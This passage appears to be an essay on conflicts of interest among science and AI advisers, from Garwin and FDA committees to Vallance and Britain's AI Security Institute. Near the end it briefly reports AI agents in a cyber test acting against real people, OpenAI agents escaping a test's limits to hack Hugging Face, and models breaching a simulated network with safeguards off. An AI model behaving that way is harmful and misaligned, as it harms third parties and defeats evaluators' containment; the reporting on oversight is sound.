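DuBridge mentioned the Garwin report in public, and several congressional committees then invited Garwin to testify. He told them that each time Boeing missed a contract requirement, the Federal Aviation Administration issued new, weaker ones. He also wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited members of Congress who supported the plane.

Garwin's most quoted remark was that the airliner would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The design produced 125 decibels on a scale of perceived noise, and the limit for new ordinary jets was 108. Each extra 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy, so the gap of 17 means about 50 times. Garwin had chosen the more alarming of two correct comparisons. On this scale an extra 10 decibels sounds only about twice as noisy to a listener, so people near the runway would have heard something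 like three jumbo jets' worth of noise.

It is debatable whether Garwin was entitled to testify. A president who expects his advisers to campaign against him may stop asking for candid advice, or choose only people who agree with him. Garwin also got some of the attention because he had been an insider. But he had no duty to support the programme in public, and he didn't release the secret report.

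The administration strengthened Garwin's case by misrepresenting its advisers' views. William Magruder, who ran the programme at the Department of Transportation, said there was no evidence that the plane was likely to significantly harm the environment, and that the government's scientific advisers of the past five years agreed. Several of them had said the opposite in writing. If they had all kept silent, Congress would have voted on a false account of their advice. An adviser has good reason to keep his advice to the president confidential, but much less reason to stay silent when officials misreport it.

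The rules of 1962 and 1963 didn't deal with this. They covered advisers' financial interests, and IBM built no airliners. It did sell computers to Boeing and to airlines, so Garwin would have kept quiet if he had wanted to please his employer's customers. His job at IBM may have helped him to speak, since unlike DuBridge, a full-time official, he didn't depend on the White House for a living.

### Edward David and the end of the committee

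In September 1970 Nixon replaced DuBridge with Edward David, an engineer from Bell Laboratories. David also refused to release the Garwin report, and he campaigned for the plane. When the Senate voted against it in December, he and 34 prominent scientists and engineers issued a statement calling the vote the wrong approach to new technology. Bell had no obvious stake in airliners, and David was now working full time for Nixon, so loyalty to the president or belief in the technology explains his position better than his ties to Bell do.

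The House approved money for the supersonic transport in May 1970 by 176 votes to 172, and the Senate rejected it in December by 52 to 41. Both houses ended the programme in March 1971. Garwin had changed nothing inside the administration, and his influence on the votes is hard to separate from other people's. Primack and von Hippel think that William Shurcliff, who ran a league against the sonic boom from his home in his spare time, was perhaps the most effective of the scientists. They also conclude that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had more urgent uses for the money. Expert testimony that the plane was a poor investment made that choice easier.

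Two citizens had sued for the Garwin report under the Freedom of Information Act. A lower court sided with the White House, holding that David's office was part of the president's staff and not an agency subject to the Act. An appeals court overturned that decision on 13 April 1971, a few weeks after Congress had cancelled the plane, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Freedom of Information Act exemptions tightly construed* (1971). The ruling in *Soucie v. David* (Bazelon, 1971) came too late to affect the dispute over the plane, but it made it harder for later presidents to withhold scientific advice by keeping it in the White House.

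In January 1973 Nixon announced that he would abolish David's office, and the advisory committee ended with it. David had already resigned. The official reason was to reduce the White House staff. Many scientists blamed Garwin's testimony and some committee members' public opposition to Nixon's anti-missile system. Both probably contributed, though Nixon's close advisers had already been consulting the committee less. Although Garwin had helped to stop one bad project, the president lost a source of independent advice on many others. Congress restored a White House science office in 1976.

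### The ban on financial interests, and two waivers

The 1962 statute is much stricter about money than about loyalty. One part of it, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, makes it a crime for an official to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would affect his own finances or those of his spouse, minor children or employer. Giving advice counts as taking part, and the ban also covers special government employees.

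A "particular matter" includes a contract, a drug licence or a rule aimed at a single industry, but not a broad policy that affects many different groups. An employee of a frontier AI company could therefore advise on national research spending, but would need permission to advise on a rule that applied only to such companies.

There are two main waivers. For the first, the official who appoints an adviser must find in writing, after full disclosure, that the adviser's interest is too small to be likely to affect their integrity. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, received this kind in 2025. The second is only for special government employees on formal advisory committees. It can go to someone with a large conflict, because the official certifies that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict.

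The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has used waivers for the outside experts on its advisory committees. Most are academics, and many of the best have worked with drug companies. By the early 1990s the rules had caused enough trouble that FDA commissioner David Kessler asked for advice on them, according to the National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*. Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007 and relaxed the limits in 2012.

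### Do ties change votes?

FDA advisory committees are the best place to measure whether advisers with financial ties give different advice, because members disclose their ties and then vote in public on specific questions. The FDA is not required to follow these votes, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* reports that it did so in most cases between 2010 and 2021.

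The most informative study is *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), by the health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter. She collected 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 drug meetings from 1997 to 2011, and estimated how the odds of voting for the sponsor, the company that makes the drug, varied with members' financial ties. Her estimates are odds ratios, where a ratio of 2 turns even odds into two to one, or a probability of 67 percent.

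| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio, compared with no ties | Probability of a vote for the sponsor, if it would be 50% without ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% | 0.03 |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% | 0.48 |
| On an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% | 0.005 |

Members with ties only to the sponsor favoured it more often than members with no ties. Members who also had ties to its competitors did not differ detectably from members with no ties. A person who works with several companies may have no reason to favour any one of them. Companies may also compete for the same leading experts, whose opinions are hard to buy.

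The contrast is less firm than it looks. Only one of the two estimates is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that they differ from each other. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference between them is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. One other result supports the contrast. Members who had received speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to favour the sponsor than members with no ties, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014).

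The large figure for advisory boards is probably based on few people, because advisory board seats were not among the six most common ties. Consulting made up 34 percent of conflicts and ownership 25 percent. According to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*, Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, has since described the overall effect as about 10 percentage points. She described the effect of an advisory role or a financial stake as a rise from 50 to 85 percent.

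None of this shows that money caused the votes. A company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already think highly of its drug, and those doctors would have voted for it without being paid. Advisers with industry ties also tend to publish more and win more government research grants, so some may know more about the drug. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to assign ties at random, which nobody can do.

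### Later studies

Other researchers have found weaker or mixed results. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, a 2006 study led by Peter Lurie, found that removing members with conflicts would not have changed the majority at any meeting it covered. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* combined four studies of 629 advisory committee reports. Reports with financial conflicts were 1.2 times as likely to favour the drug, but the plausible range of 0.99 to 1.45 just includes no effect. The reviewers warned that most of the studies they examined compared documents that could differ in other ways, such as the drugs they covered.

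Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between members' ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. Cooper and Golec also found that after a law effectively excluded members with conflicts, members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose. If the excluded members had been pushing committees towards approval, those votes should have fallen. However, drugs and standards also change over time, so the law may not explain the whole rise.

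Strict rules can at least reduce the number of advisers' financial ties. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, found that the share of members reporting a conflict at meetings of the main federal committee on vaccine use fell from 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. Most of the remaining ties were research grants. Since 2016, fewer than 1 percent of members have reported consulting income, shares or royalties. These figures cover only what members report, and the agencies' definitions may have changed between those years.

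Rules about financial conflicts also don't cover an adviser's convictions. In December 2011 an FDA committee voted 15 to 11 that the benefits of birth-control pills such as Yaz outweighed the risk of blood clots. Journalists later found that several members had ties to companies that made or sold the pills. The FDA had let them vote, but not Sidney Wolfe, a physician at the consumer group Public Citizen, because the group had already advised women against Yaz. *Red Tape Tightrope* (2014), a law-review article, uses the case to argue for tighter rules. Anyone could check the reasons for Wolfe's public opinion, but most viewers of the meeting didn't know that some members had consulted for the companies.

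Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to the ties of patient and consumer representatives on the committees, although some are active in groups that drug companies help to fund.

The drug studies offer little direct evidence about someone like Garwin, who worked full time for one company. Drug company employees normally sit on FDA drug committees as nonvoting industry representatives. The members Pham-Kanter studied were mostly professors with side income from companies, and a salary is a much stronger tie than a consulting fee.

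## Patrick Vallance: from GSK to UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser

Unlike Richard Garwin, who advised part-time and stayed at IBM, Patrick Vallance gave up his company job to become a full-time official, though he kept some of his shares. He ran research at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) until March 2018 and was the British government's chief scientific adviser from April 2018 to April 2023. Two years after he took the post, the government urgently needed a Covid-19 vaccine, and GSK was one of the companies that offered to supply one.

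### What the adviser can decide

The chief scientific adviser heads the Government Office for Science and answers to the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant. No law defines the post, according to the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser*. The adviser cannot license a drug, sign a contract or make a regulation, and the adviser's power comes mostly from access. During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, David King, then the chief scientific adviser, saw the prime minister at least once a day for six weeks.

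In an emergency, the adviser can also convene the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel whose membership changes with the crisis, and co-chairs it with the chief medical officer. Ministers decide what to do with its advice.

The UK government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials* lists several codes that govern the adviser's interests, including the Civil Service Code, the Seven Principles of Public Life and a code of practice for scientific committees. The most important rule on shares is in the Civil Service Management Code. Officials may own shares, but they must tell their department about any holding whose value they could increase through their position, and must follow its instructions on keeping or selling it. An American official would normally need a waiver to work on a matter that affected such a holding. The British code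 leaves the arrangement to the department and does not require public disclosure.

Vallance was a professor of medicine at University College London before he joined GSK in 2006. He became its head of research and development in 2012 and joined the board in 2017, according to Chemistry World's *GlaxoSmithKline's head of R&D will take up new post in March 2018*. By September 2020 he had cashed in more than £5 million of GSK shares but still held a deferred bonus of 43,111 shares, worth about £600,000. Companies usually pay such bonuses on a fixed later date, so he may not have been free to sell these.

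### The case for a vaccine taskforce

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) told the public inquiry into the pandemic that vaccines were the health department's responsibility, not Vallance's, and that he became involved largely because of his background in medicine, pharmacology and industry. It warned that the government could not count on future advisers to have the same expertise.

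By the end of January 2020, Vallance was discussing mRNA vaccines, a new type that no regulator had yet approved, with people in universities, companies and government. By March he and the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, had secured a £30 million research fund, part of which went to vaccine work at Oxford University. He thought the health department was too stretched to run a vaccine programme as well, and asked Alexandra Jones, a senior official in the business department, to help him set up a separate body. Jones (2025), in *Vaccine Taskforce*, credits him with the idea. Others had similar ideas, and in late March the head of the BioIndustry Association, a trade body, asked him about a taskforce.

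Vallance and Jones started with an expert board drawn from universities, industry and the medicines regulator. One member was Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in drug companies. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the officials knew little about the drug industry and had no close relationships with vaccine makers. She had known Vallance since 2006 through his work at GSK, and he approved her nomination. His contacts helped the government find capable people quickly, but they also meant it recruited from his existing network.

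The taskforce paid for several vaccines at once, expecting most of them to fail. Drug companies routinely invest this way, but governments rarely do, because auditors and newspapers can later call each failure a waste. As a former head of drug research, Vallance was well placed to argue for the approach.

Other people turned the plan into a working organisation. The Oxford professor John Bell, who joined in the spring, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the group Vallance had assembled risked talking without acting. Bingham became its chair on 5 May, reporting to the prime minister. On 2 December 2020 Britain's regulator approved a Covid-19 vaccine, meeting the taskforce's target of having one by the end of the year.

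In April 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* praised the taskforce, along with Britain's research infrastructure and its regulator. Without Vallance, the government would probably have started buying vaccines later, or with less knowledge of what it was buying, though the vaccines would still have existed because Oxford and the companies were already developing them. The creation of the taskforce in April 2020 is the clearest example of his influence on policy.

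### The shares and the vaccine contracts

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 April | Vallance chairs the first formal meeting of the expert board |
| End of April | Oxford University and AstraZeneca, a rival of GSK, agree to develop a vaccine together |
| 5 May | Bingham takes over the taskforce |
| July | GSK and the French company Sanofi agree to supply Britain with up to 60 million doses, subject to a final contract |
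| August | A panel of ministers begins to review the taskforce's larger investments |
| 24 September | The Telegraph reports Vallance's shareholding |

Matt Hancock, the health secretary, said he had learned of the shares from the newspapers. Asked whether Vallance should have told him, he replied "No, not particularly", because what mattered was that Vallance followed the rules. The Jersey Evening Post's *No conflict of interest in Vallance holding vaccine company shares* (2020) reports that he also pointed out that the Oxford vaccine belonged to one of GSK's biggest competitors. The government said Vallance had "no input into contractual and commercial decisions on vaccine procurement", which ministers made.

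A senior Conservative MP and former cabinet minister said that Vallance should have disclosed his shareholding, according to *UK's chief scientific adviser has £600k shareholding in firm* (Peat, 2020). In the medical journal BMJ, *Conflicts of interest among the UK government's covid-19 advisers* (Thacker, 2020) described the shares as part of a wider pattern of secrecy about advisers' finances. It quoted Margaret McCartney, a Scottish doctor who campaigns for financial transparency. She feared that a lack of openness would waste the work of many honest scientists.

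Hancock was wrong to deny that there was a conflict of interest, since Vallance owned shares in a company that was negotiating with the government he advised on vaccines. Hancock's point about AstraZeneca is better evidence that the shares did not bias Vallance. Vallance spent March and April building relationships with Oxford and AstraZeneca, Moderna and Pfizer, which were all competing with GSK to develop a vaccine. But this isn't evidence either way about the later agreement with GSK.

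Most of the evidence supports the government's claim that Vallance stayed out of commercial decisions. The science department says that after Bingham's appointment he gave only occasional advice when asked, and the GSK agreement came more than two months later. But Vallance was one of the department's ministers when it made that statement in January 2025, so it was not a neutral source. Press reports in September 2020 still described him as leading the government's expert panel on vaccines, and Thacker's article in December described him as heading the taskforce. If he kept chairing the panel, he could have influenced which vaccines looked promising without seeing any contracts.

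Vallance stood to gain less than the reported value of his GSK shares might suggest. If the agreement had raised GSK's share price by 1 percent, his holding would have gained about £6,000. The vaccine also arrived too late to matter much, and Britain first used it in the spring of 2023. The greater harm was to public confidence, and openness could have avoided much of it. The government could have published the holding when it put Vallance in charge of the vaccine effort, or he could have promised to give away any gain. Officials checked Bingham in detail for conflicts of interest, and she left several company boards before starting.

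Moncef Slaoui, another former senior GSK executive, ran the American vaccine programme under an arrangement that exempted him from the usual disclosure rules. He too faced criticism over his drug company shares.

### SAGE and its members' interests

In April 2020 Vallance wrote to Parliament that SAGE's membership and minutes would not be published until the group stopped meeting about Covid-19. He argued that secrecy protected members from lobbying. Rob Weissman of the American consumer group Public Citizen told Thacker that companies always know whom to lobby, so the secrecy would only keep the public uninformed. Within days the Guardian published the names, including that of the prime minister's chief political adviser, Dominic Cummings. In late May the government began publishing the minutes, and Vallance now called openness "a social imperative".

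The government took longer to publish the financial interests of SAGE members. Members had to declare these interests to the Government Office for Science, and a parliamentary committee had asked as early as 2011 for the declarations to be public. But in early December the office would give the BMJ only a blank copy of the form. The government published a register of interests later that month, about ten months into the pandemic.

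The secrecy made it hard to check what advisers said about their interests. Newspapers found that John Bell, who advised the government on testing as well as vaccines, held £773,000 of shares in the drug company Roche. Roche had sold the government £13.5 million of antibody tests in May 2020. Bell said he had disclosed his interests and had known nothing about the contract until it was signed. That may well be true, but neither the business department nor Oxford would show the BMJ his declarations.

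Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google's AI company, DeepMind, attended one SAGE meeting in March 2020. He had no power to make decisions there, and attending once is very weak evidence of influence. DeepMind had little obvious stake in decisions about lockdowns, although technology companies in general could hope for health data and contracts. Vallance had already dealt with DeepMind as head of research at GSK.

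### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021, when Britain chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, Vallance led a project to speed up the response to the next pandemic. After the Covid-19 threat emerged, it had taken 138 days to get an effective treatment, 236 to get an approved rapid test and just over 300 to get an approved vaccine. Vallance's group proposed that in the next pandemic all three should be ready within 100 days.

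The group had about 20 members, including people from the World Health Organization and directors of multinational drug companies, according to Research Professional News' *Partnership will advise G7 leaders on how to slash vaccine development timeline*. One member was Andrew Witty, who had been chief executive of GSK during most of Vallance's time there and by then ran the American health insurer UnitedHealth. The British government called the group independent, and the G7 governments did not instruct it, but it was not independent of the industry it wrote about.

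The group first met on 20 April 2021 and published its report on 12 June. In between, British ministers invited company chief executives to Oxford to discuss the draft recommendations, according to the UK government's *Government and life science industry join forces on 100 Days Mission*. The companies backed the goal, and about two weeks later the G7 leaders welcomed it at their summit in Cornwall.

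The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine research, had already set a 100-day target for vaccines, and its chief executive sat on Vallance's group. The group extended the target to treatments and tests, added 25 recommendations and got seven heads of government to endorse it within two months. Another British adviser could have chaired the project, but few would have been as credible with both drug companies and governments.

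The recommendations included some demands on companies, such as preparing for pandemics in quiet years when they have no buyers. They would also benefit companies considerably, because quicker trials, simpler approval and public money for early research all lower the cost of making drugs. The interests of companies and the public overlapped here, as they had in the chemical weapons talks.

The G7 leaders' welcome did not oblige any government to spend money or change a law. Still, the project continued after the summit. In March 2022 the British government, CEPI and five industry associations issued a joint statement on carrying it out. The G20, a larger group of major economies, also welcomed the goal, and a permanent secretariat now promotes the recommendations.

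### From drug research to AI policy

Vallance's main work on AI as chief scientific adviser was a review of how Britain should regulate digital technologies, which the Treasury published in March 2023. He recommended an AI "sandbox" in which companies could try out new products under the supervision of several regulators at once. He also asked the government to settle how copyright law applied to AI models that generate text and images, and favoured letting developers mine available text and images to train them. That would have helped AI companies but hurt some writers and artists.

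The government accepted the recommendations, including the one on copyright, but talks between AI developers and rights holders on a voluntary code ended in early 2024 without agreement. The review therefore influenced the government's stated position more than the law.

Vallance had consulted a range of companies for the review, including Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-out that uses AI to discover drugs. In February 2024, ten months after he left office, Isomorphic offered him a paid, part-time advisory post. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted former officials' jobs, approved it with conditions. Its *Advice Letter* barred him from using privileged information and, until two years after he left office, from lobbying the government for the company. It made an exception for the medicines regulator, on the grounds that his contacts there came from his earlier career.

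The committee found no sign that the job was a reward, because Vallance had made no decisions specific to Isomorphic. That seems fair, since a drug discovery company had obvious reasons to want a former head of drug research. But the committee's test, like the American rules that governed Garwin, would not cover advice that helped a whole industry.

Vallance became science minister in July 2024, weeks after the committee's letter appeared, and had to give up any paid outside jobs. During his two years in the post, other ministers were in charge of AI policy. Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance quits as science minister* (2026) reports that he resigned in July 2026, citing personal reasons, amid rumours that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, would break up his department.

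Four days later Burnham made him chair of a new AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy and promotes the use of AI in public services. The taskforce sits in the prime minister's department, which also took over responsibility for Britain's AI Security Institute. Vallance reports directly to the prime minister, while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, runs the taskforce and attends cabinet.

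The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) presents the Vaccine Taskforce as a model and credits Vallance with leading it and delivering the vaccination programme. That overstates his part, since he handed over to Bingham seven months before the first vaccination. The comparison is also limited because the Vaccine Taskforce had one measurable goal and a deadline, whereas the AI Taskforce has several broad goals. Vallance's new post probably gives him more say over AI than he had as chief scientific adviser. Angela McLean, chief scientific adviser since April 2023, was a professor of mathematical biology at Oxford and the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser. As a member of the House of Lords, Vallance must now list his financial interests in a public register.

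## Britain's AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on the most capable AI models, which it said would follow the example of the Vaccine Taskforce. The new taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute, a government laboratory that tests models from frontier AI companies for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Few people outside those companies knew how to run such tests, so the government recruited from the companies and their investors.

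The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of progress surprised even them. The dates don't quite fit, because the government had announced the taskforce that became the institute a month earlier. But that announcement was mostly about helping Britain build and adopt AI models, and by the autumn the taskforce was working on safety. The three executives may well have contributed to that change.

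Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic, so he is not a neutral witness. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the official advice on that job, notes that he had not had access to government information for 14 months and would not advise on specific British policy matters.

The institute can test models, publish its findings and advise ministers, but it cannot block a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute also has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

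### Ian Hogarth sells his shares

Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who owned shares in Anthropic, to chair the taskforce from June 2023. Two months earlier, Hogarth had warned in the Financial Times against a race to build "God-like AI".

Hogarth agreed to hold no investments directly related to the taskforce's work, according to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He sold his shares in Anthropic and in two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company that works for the government, although officials considered the company outside the taskforce's remit. He kept his shares in Stability AI, which makes image generators, but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.

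The sale price was the shares' value when he took the post, so nothing the taskforce did afterwards could earn him money. This cost him a great deal. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in the spring of 2023, and by September 2026 its planned stock market listing could have been worth $2 trillion, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Few investors would accept such terms, and a government that always insisted on them would lose many candidates.

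Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, his investment firm, but recused himself from its decisions about companies the institute dealt with. He also stayed on the board of Oriole Networks, which develops optical links for AI data centres. So he had no direct stake in the models under test, but he could still gain if the AI industry grew. The main weakness was that DSIT first published the register on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after his appointment, so during the institute's first year the public could not see which shares he had agreed to sell.

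### Matt Clifford joins Anthropic

Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in new technology companies. In 2022 he became the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. He represented Sunak in the preparations for the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and then joined the institute's advisory board. In 2024 he wrote a plan for the new Labour government on how Britain could benefit from AI, and in January 2025 he became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities.

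DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists direct holdings in about 40 companies, including Helsing, which makes military AI, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells time on AI chips. As a condition of the January 2025 post, he had to try to sell his Faculty shares for no more than they were worth when he signed, and he later did. He could keep his other holdings, but had to make no new AI investments and stay out of public procurement decisions.

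These terms were looser than Hogarth's, probably because an adviser on the whole AI economy would otherwise have had to sell most of what he owned. They controlled his dealings better than his advice. His 2024 plan urged the government to expand the computing power it offers researchers at least twentyfold by 2030, which could help the whole industry without favouring one firm. Kennedy's 1962 rules had the same gap in controlling advice.

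Clifford also owned shares in Phasecraft, a quantum computing company that Hogarth chaired, and had money in the fund Plural Platform. A board member who invests alongside the chair is poorly placed to notice the chair's conflicts of interest.

In 2026 Clifford took a job at Anthropic while he was still chair of ARIA. According to the science minister's letter to Parliament, McDonald (2026), officials learned of his plan on 31 July. In August they agreed that he could stay at ARIA if he recused himself from decisions that might benefit Anthropic. On 2 September the company announced his appointment as managing director of international affairs, a role that covers its dealings with governments outside North America, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

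Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told the government that he could not keep both jobs without "a clear conflict of interest". In her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether some conflicts were too large for recusal to manage. According to *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026), the company had already said that he would stay out of anything involving Anthropic, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on spending. That was a fair point about individual grants, but a chair also influences an agency's strategy, and much of ARIA's research involves AI.

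Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. Onwurah said questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). McDonald let him stay until 6 November for a handover, on stricter terms. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, his new employer, and had to report to the department every two weeks.

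In January 2026, ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still listed Clifford as vice-chair of the institute's advisory board. So the prime minister who created the institute and one of its senior advisers both went to work for Anthropic, a company that it tests. Nothing suggests that either of them softened the institute's treatment of Anthropic while in office, but current officials can see from their example that such jobs are available.

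### Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung

Before becoming the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in setting up the institute and building its technical research.

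Irving's and Leung's interests are harder to check than the investors'. The department's registers cover boards, committees and people whom ministers appoint directly (DSIT, 2024). Irving and Leung joined as staff, so the registers do not show whether either of them held shares in a former employer, though staff normally come under the same civil service rule on shares as Vallance did. The public can look up what a part-time chair sold, but not what the people who design the tests own. A scientist who chooses which dangers to look for probably has more effect on a company's test results than the chair does.

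The institute's leadership has since changed. Hogarth's last listed term as chair ended in December 2025. Leung gave up her full-time posts, including prime minister's adviser on AI, for personal reasons at the end of September 2026. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce that Vallance chairs, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The institute's directors are Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, and Nate Burnikell. They signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

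### What the institute changed

At Bletchley in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, and Sunak announced the institute. Clifford prepared the summit with Jonathan Black, a senior civil servant, so it is hard to say how much of the result was Clifford's work. The testing agreement depended more on the companies' consent than on anyone's drafting.

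The institute's influence abroad is easier to trace. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and several use Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry standard. If it does, decisions the institute's staff made about how to measure danger would spread to countries that never hired anyone from an AI company. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many governments wanted to learn from the institute after it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

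In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would work on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The change spared companies some scrutiny and suited the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety. There is no sign that the institute's recruits from industry asked for it. Most of the institute's testing already concerned weapons and cyber-attacks, so the change probably affected its public statements more than its daily work.

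### Results that might embarrass a company

In spring 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

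On 1 December the AI Security Institute published results from a much harder simulated network called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended.

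This does not prove that the institute will publish findings a company dislikes. OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute said its results supported the rating. A company may even welcome a government laboratory's confirmation that its model is the best at a skill, since many customers want that skill for defence.

The institute's unpublished work may be a better test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Such findings can delay a company and cost it money shortly before a launch, but outsiders mostly cannot see how hard the institute pressed the company or what the company did in response.

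The institute has been open about its own mistakes. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests and by October had tightened its controls enough to resume most of its work. But in September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting the committee requested in July.

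### Access that others can withdraw

In early September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release just a week earlier.

A larger interruption began after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior American official, who explained that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported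 that the administration had dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The institute therefore relies on the goodwill of a few American companies and the American government. This gives it a secondary interest of its own, because it needs access to upcoming models and so has a reason not to antagonize the companies that make them. It has also signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, Irving's former employer, which gives it more to lose from a dispute. Hogarth's sale of his shares did not address this kind of dependence.

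Only a law could end the dependence on the companies. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. Two years later the blogger oliritchie was still urging the government to deliver it, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In her September letter, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after that incident. The companies benefit from the present arrangement because they get expert testing without giving up control over their models, and can point to the testing when someone proposes compulsory rules.

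A British law could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain, but the company might then release the model elsewhere first, and the White House could still object. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on testing before release, and should set standards for private testing firms and study verification. They think a country that is not an AI superpower could act as an honest broker in verification.

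### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The report does not recommend policies. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

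Bengio decided the scope and chose the writers and senior advisers. Most of the writers came from universities and research institutes. About 30 governments, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated people who commented on drafts, and outside reviewers commented too. The industry reviewers of the January 2025 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They could point out errors or ask for milder wording, but the writers did not have to agree.

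Companies probably influenced the report more by deciding what to publish and when. Work on the January 2025 edition ended in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced much better test scores for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them at the front. He had to rely largely on the company's figures because few outsiders could use the model yet.

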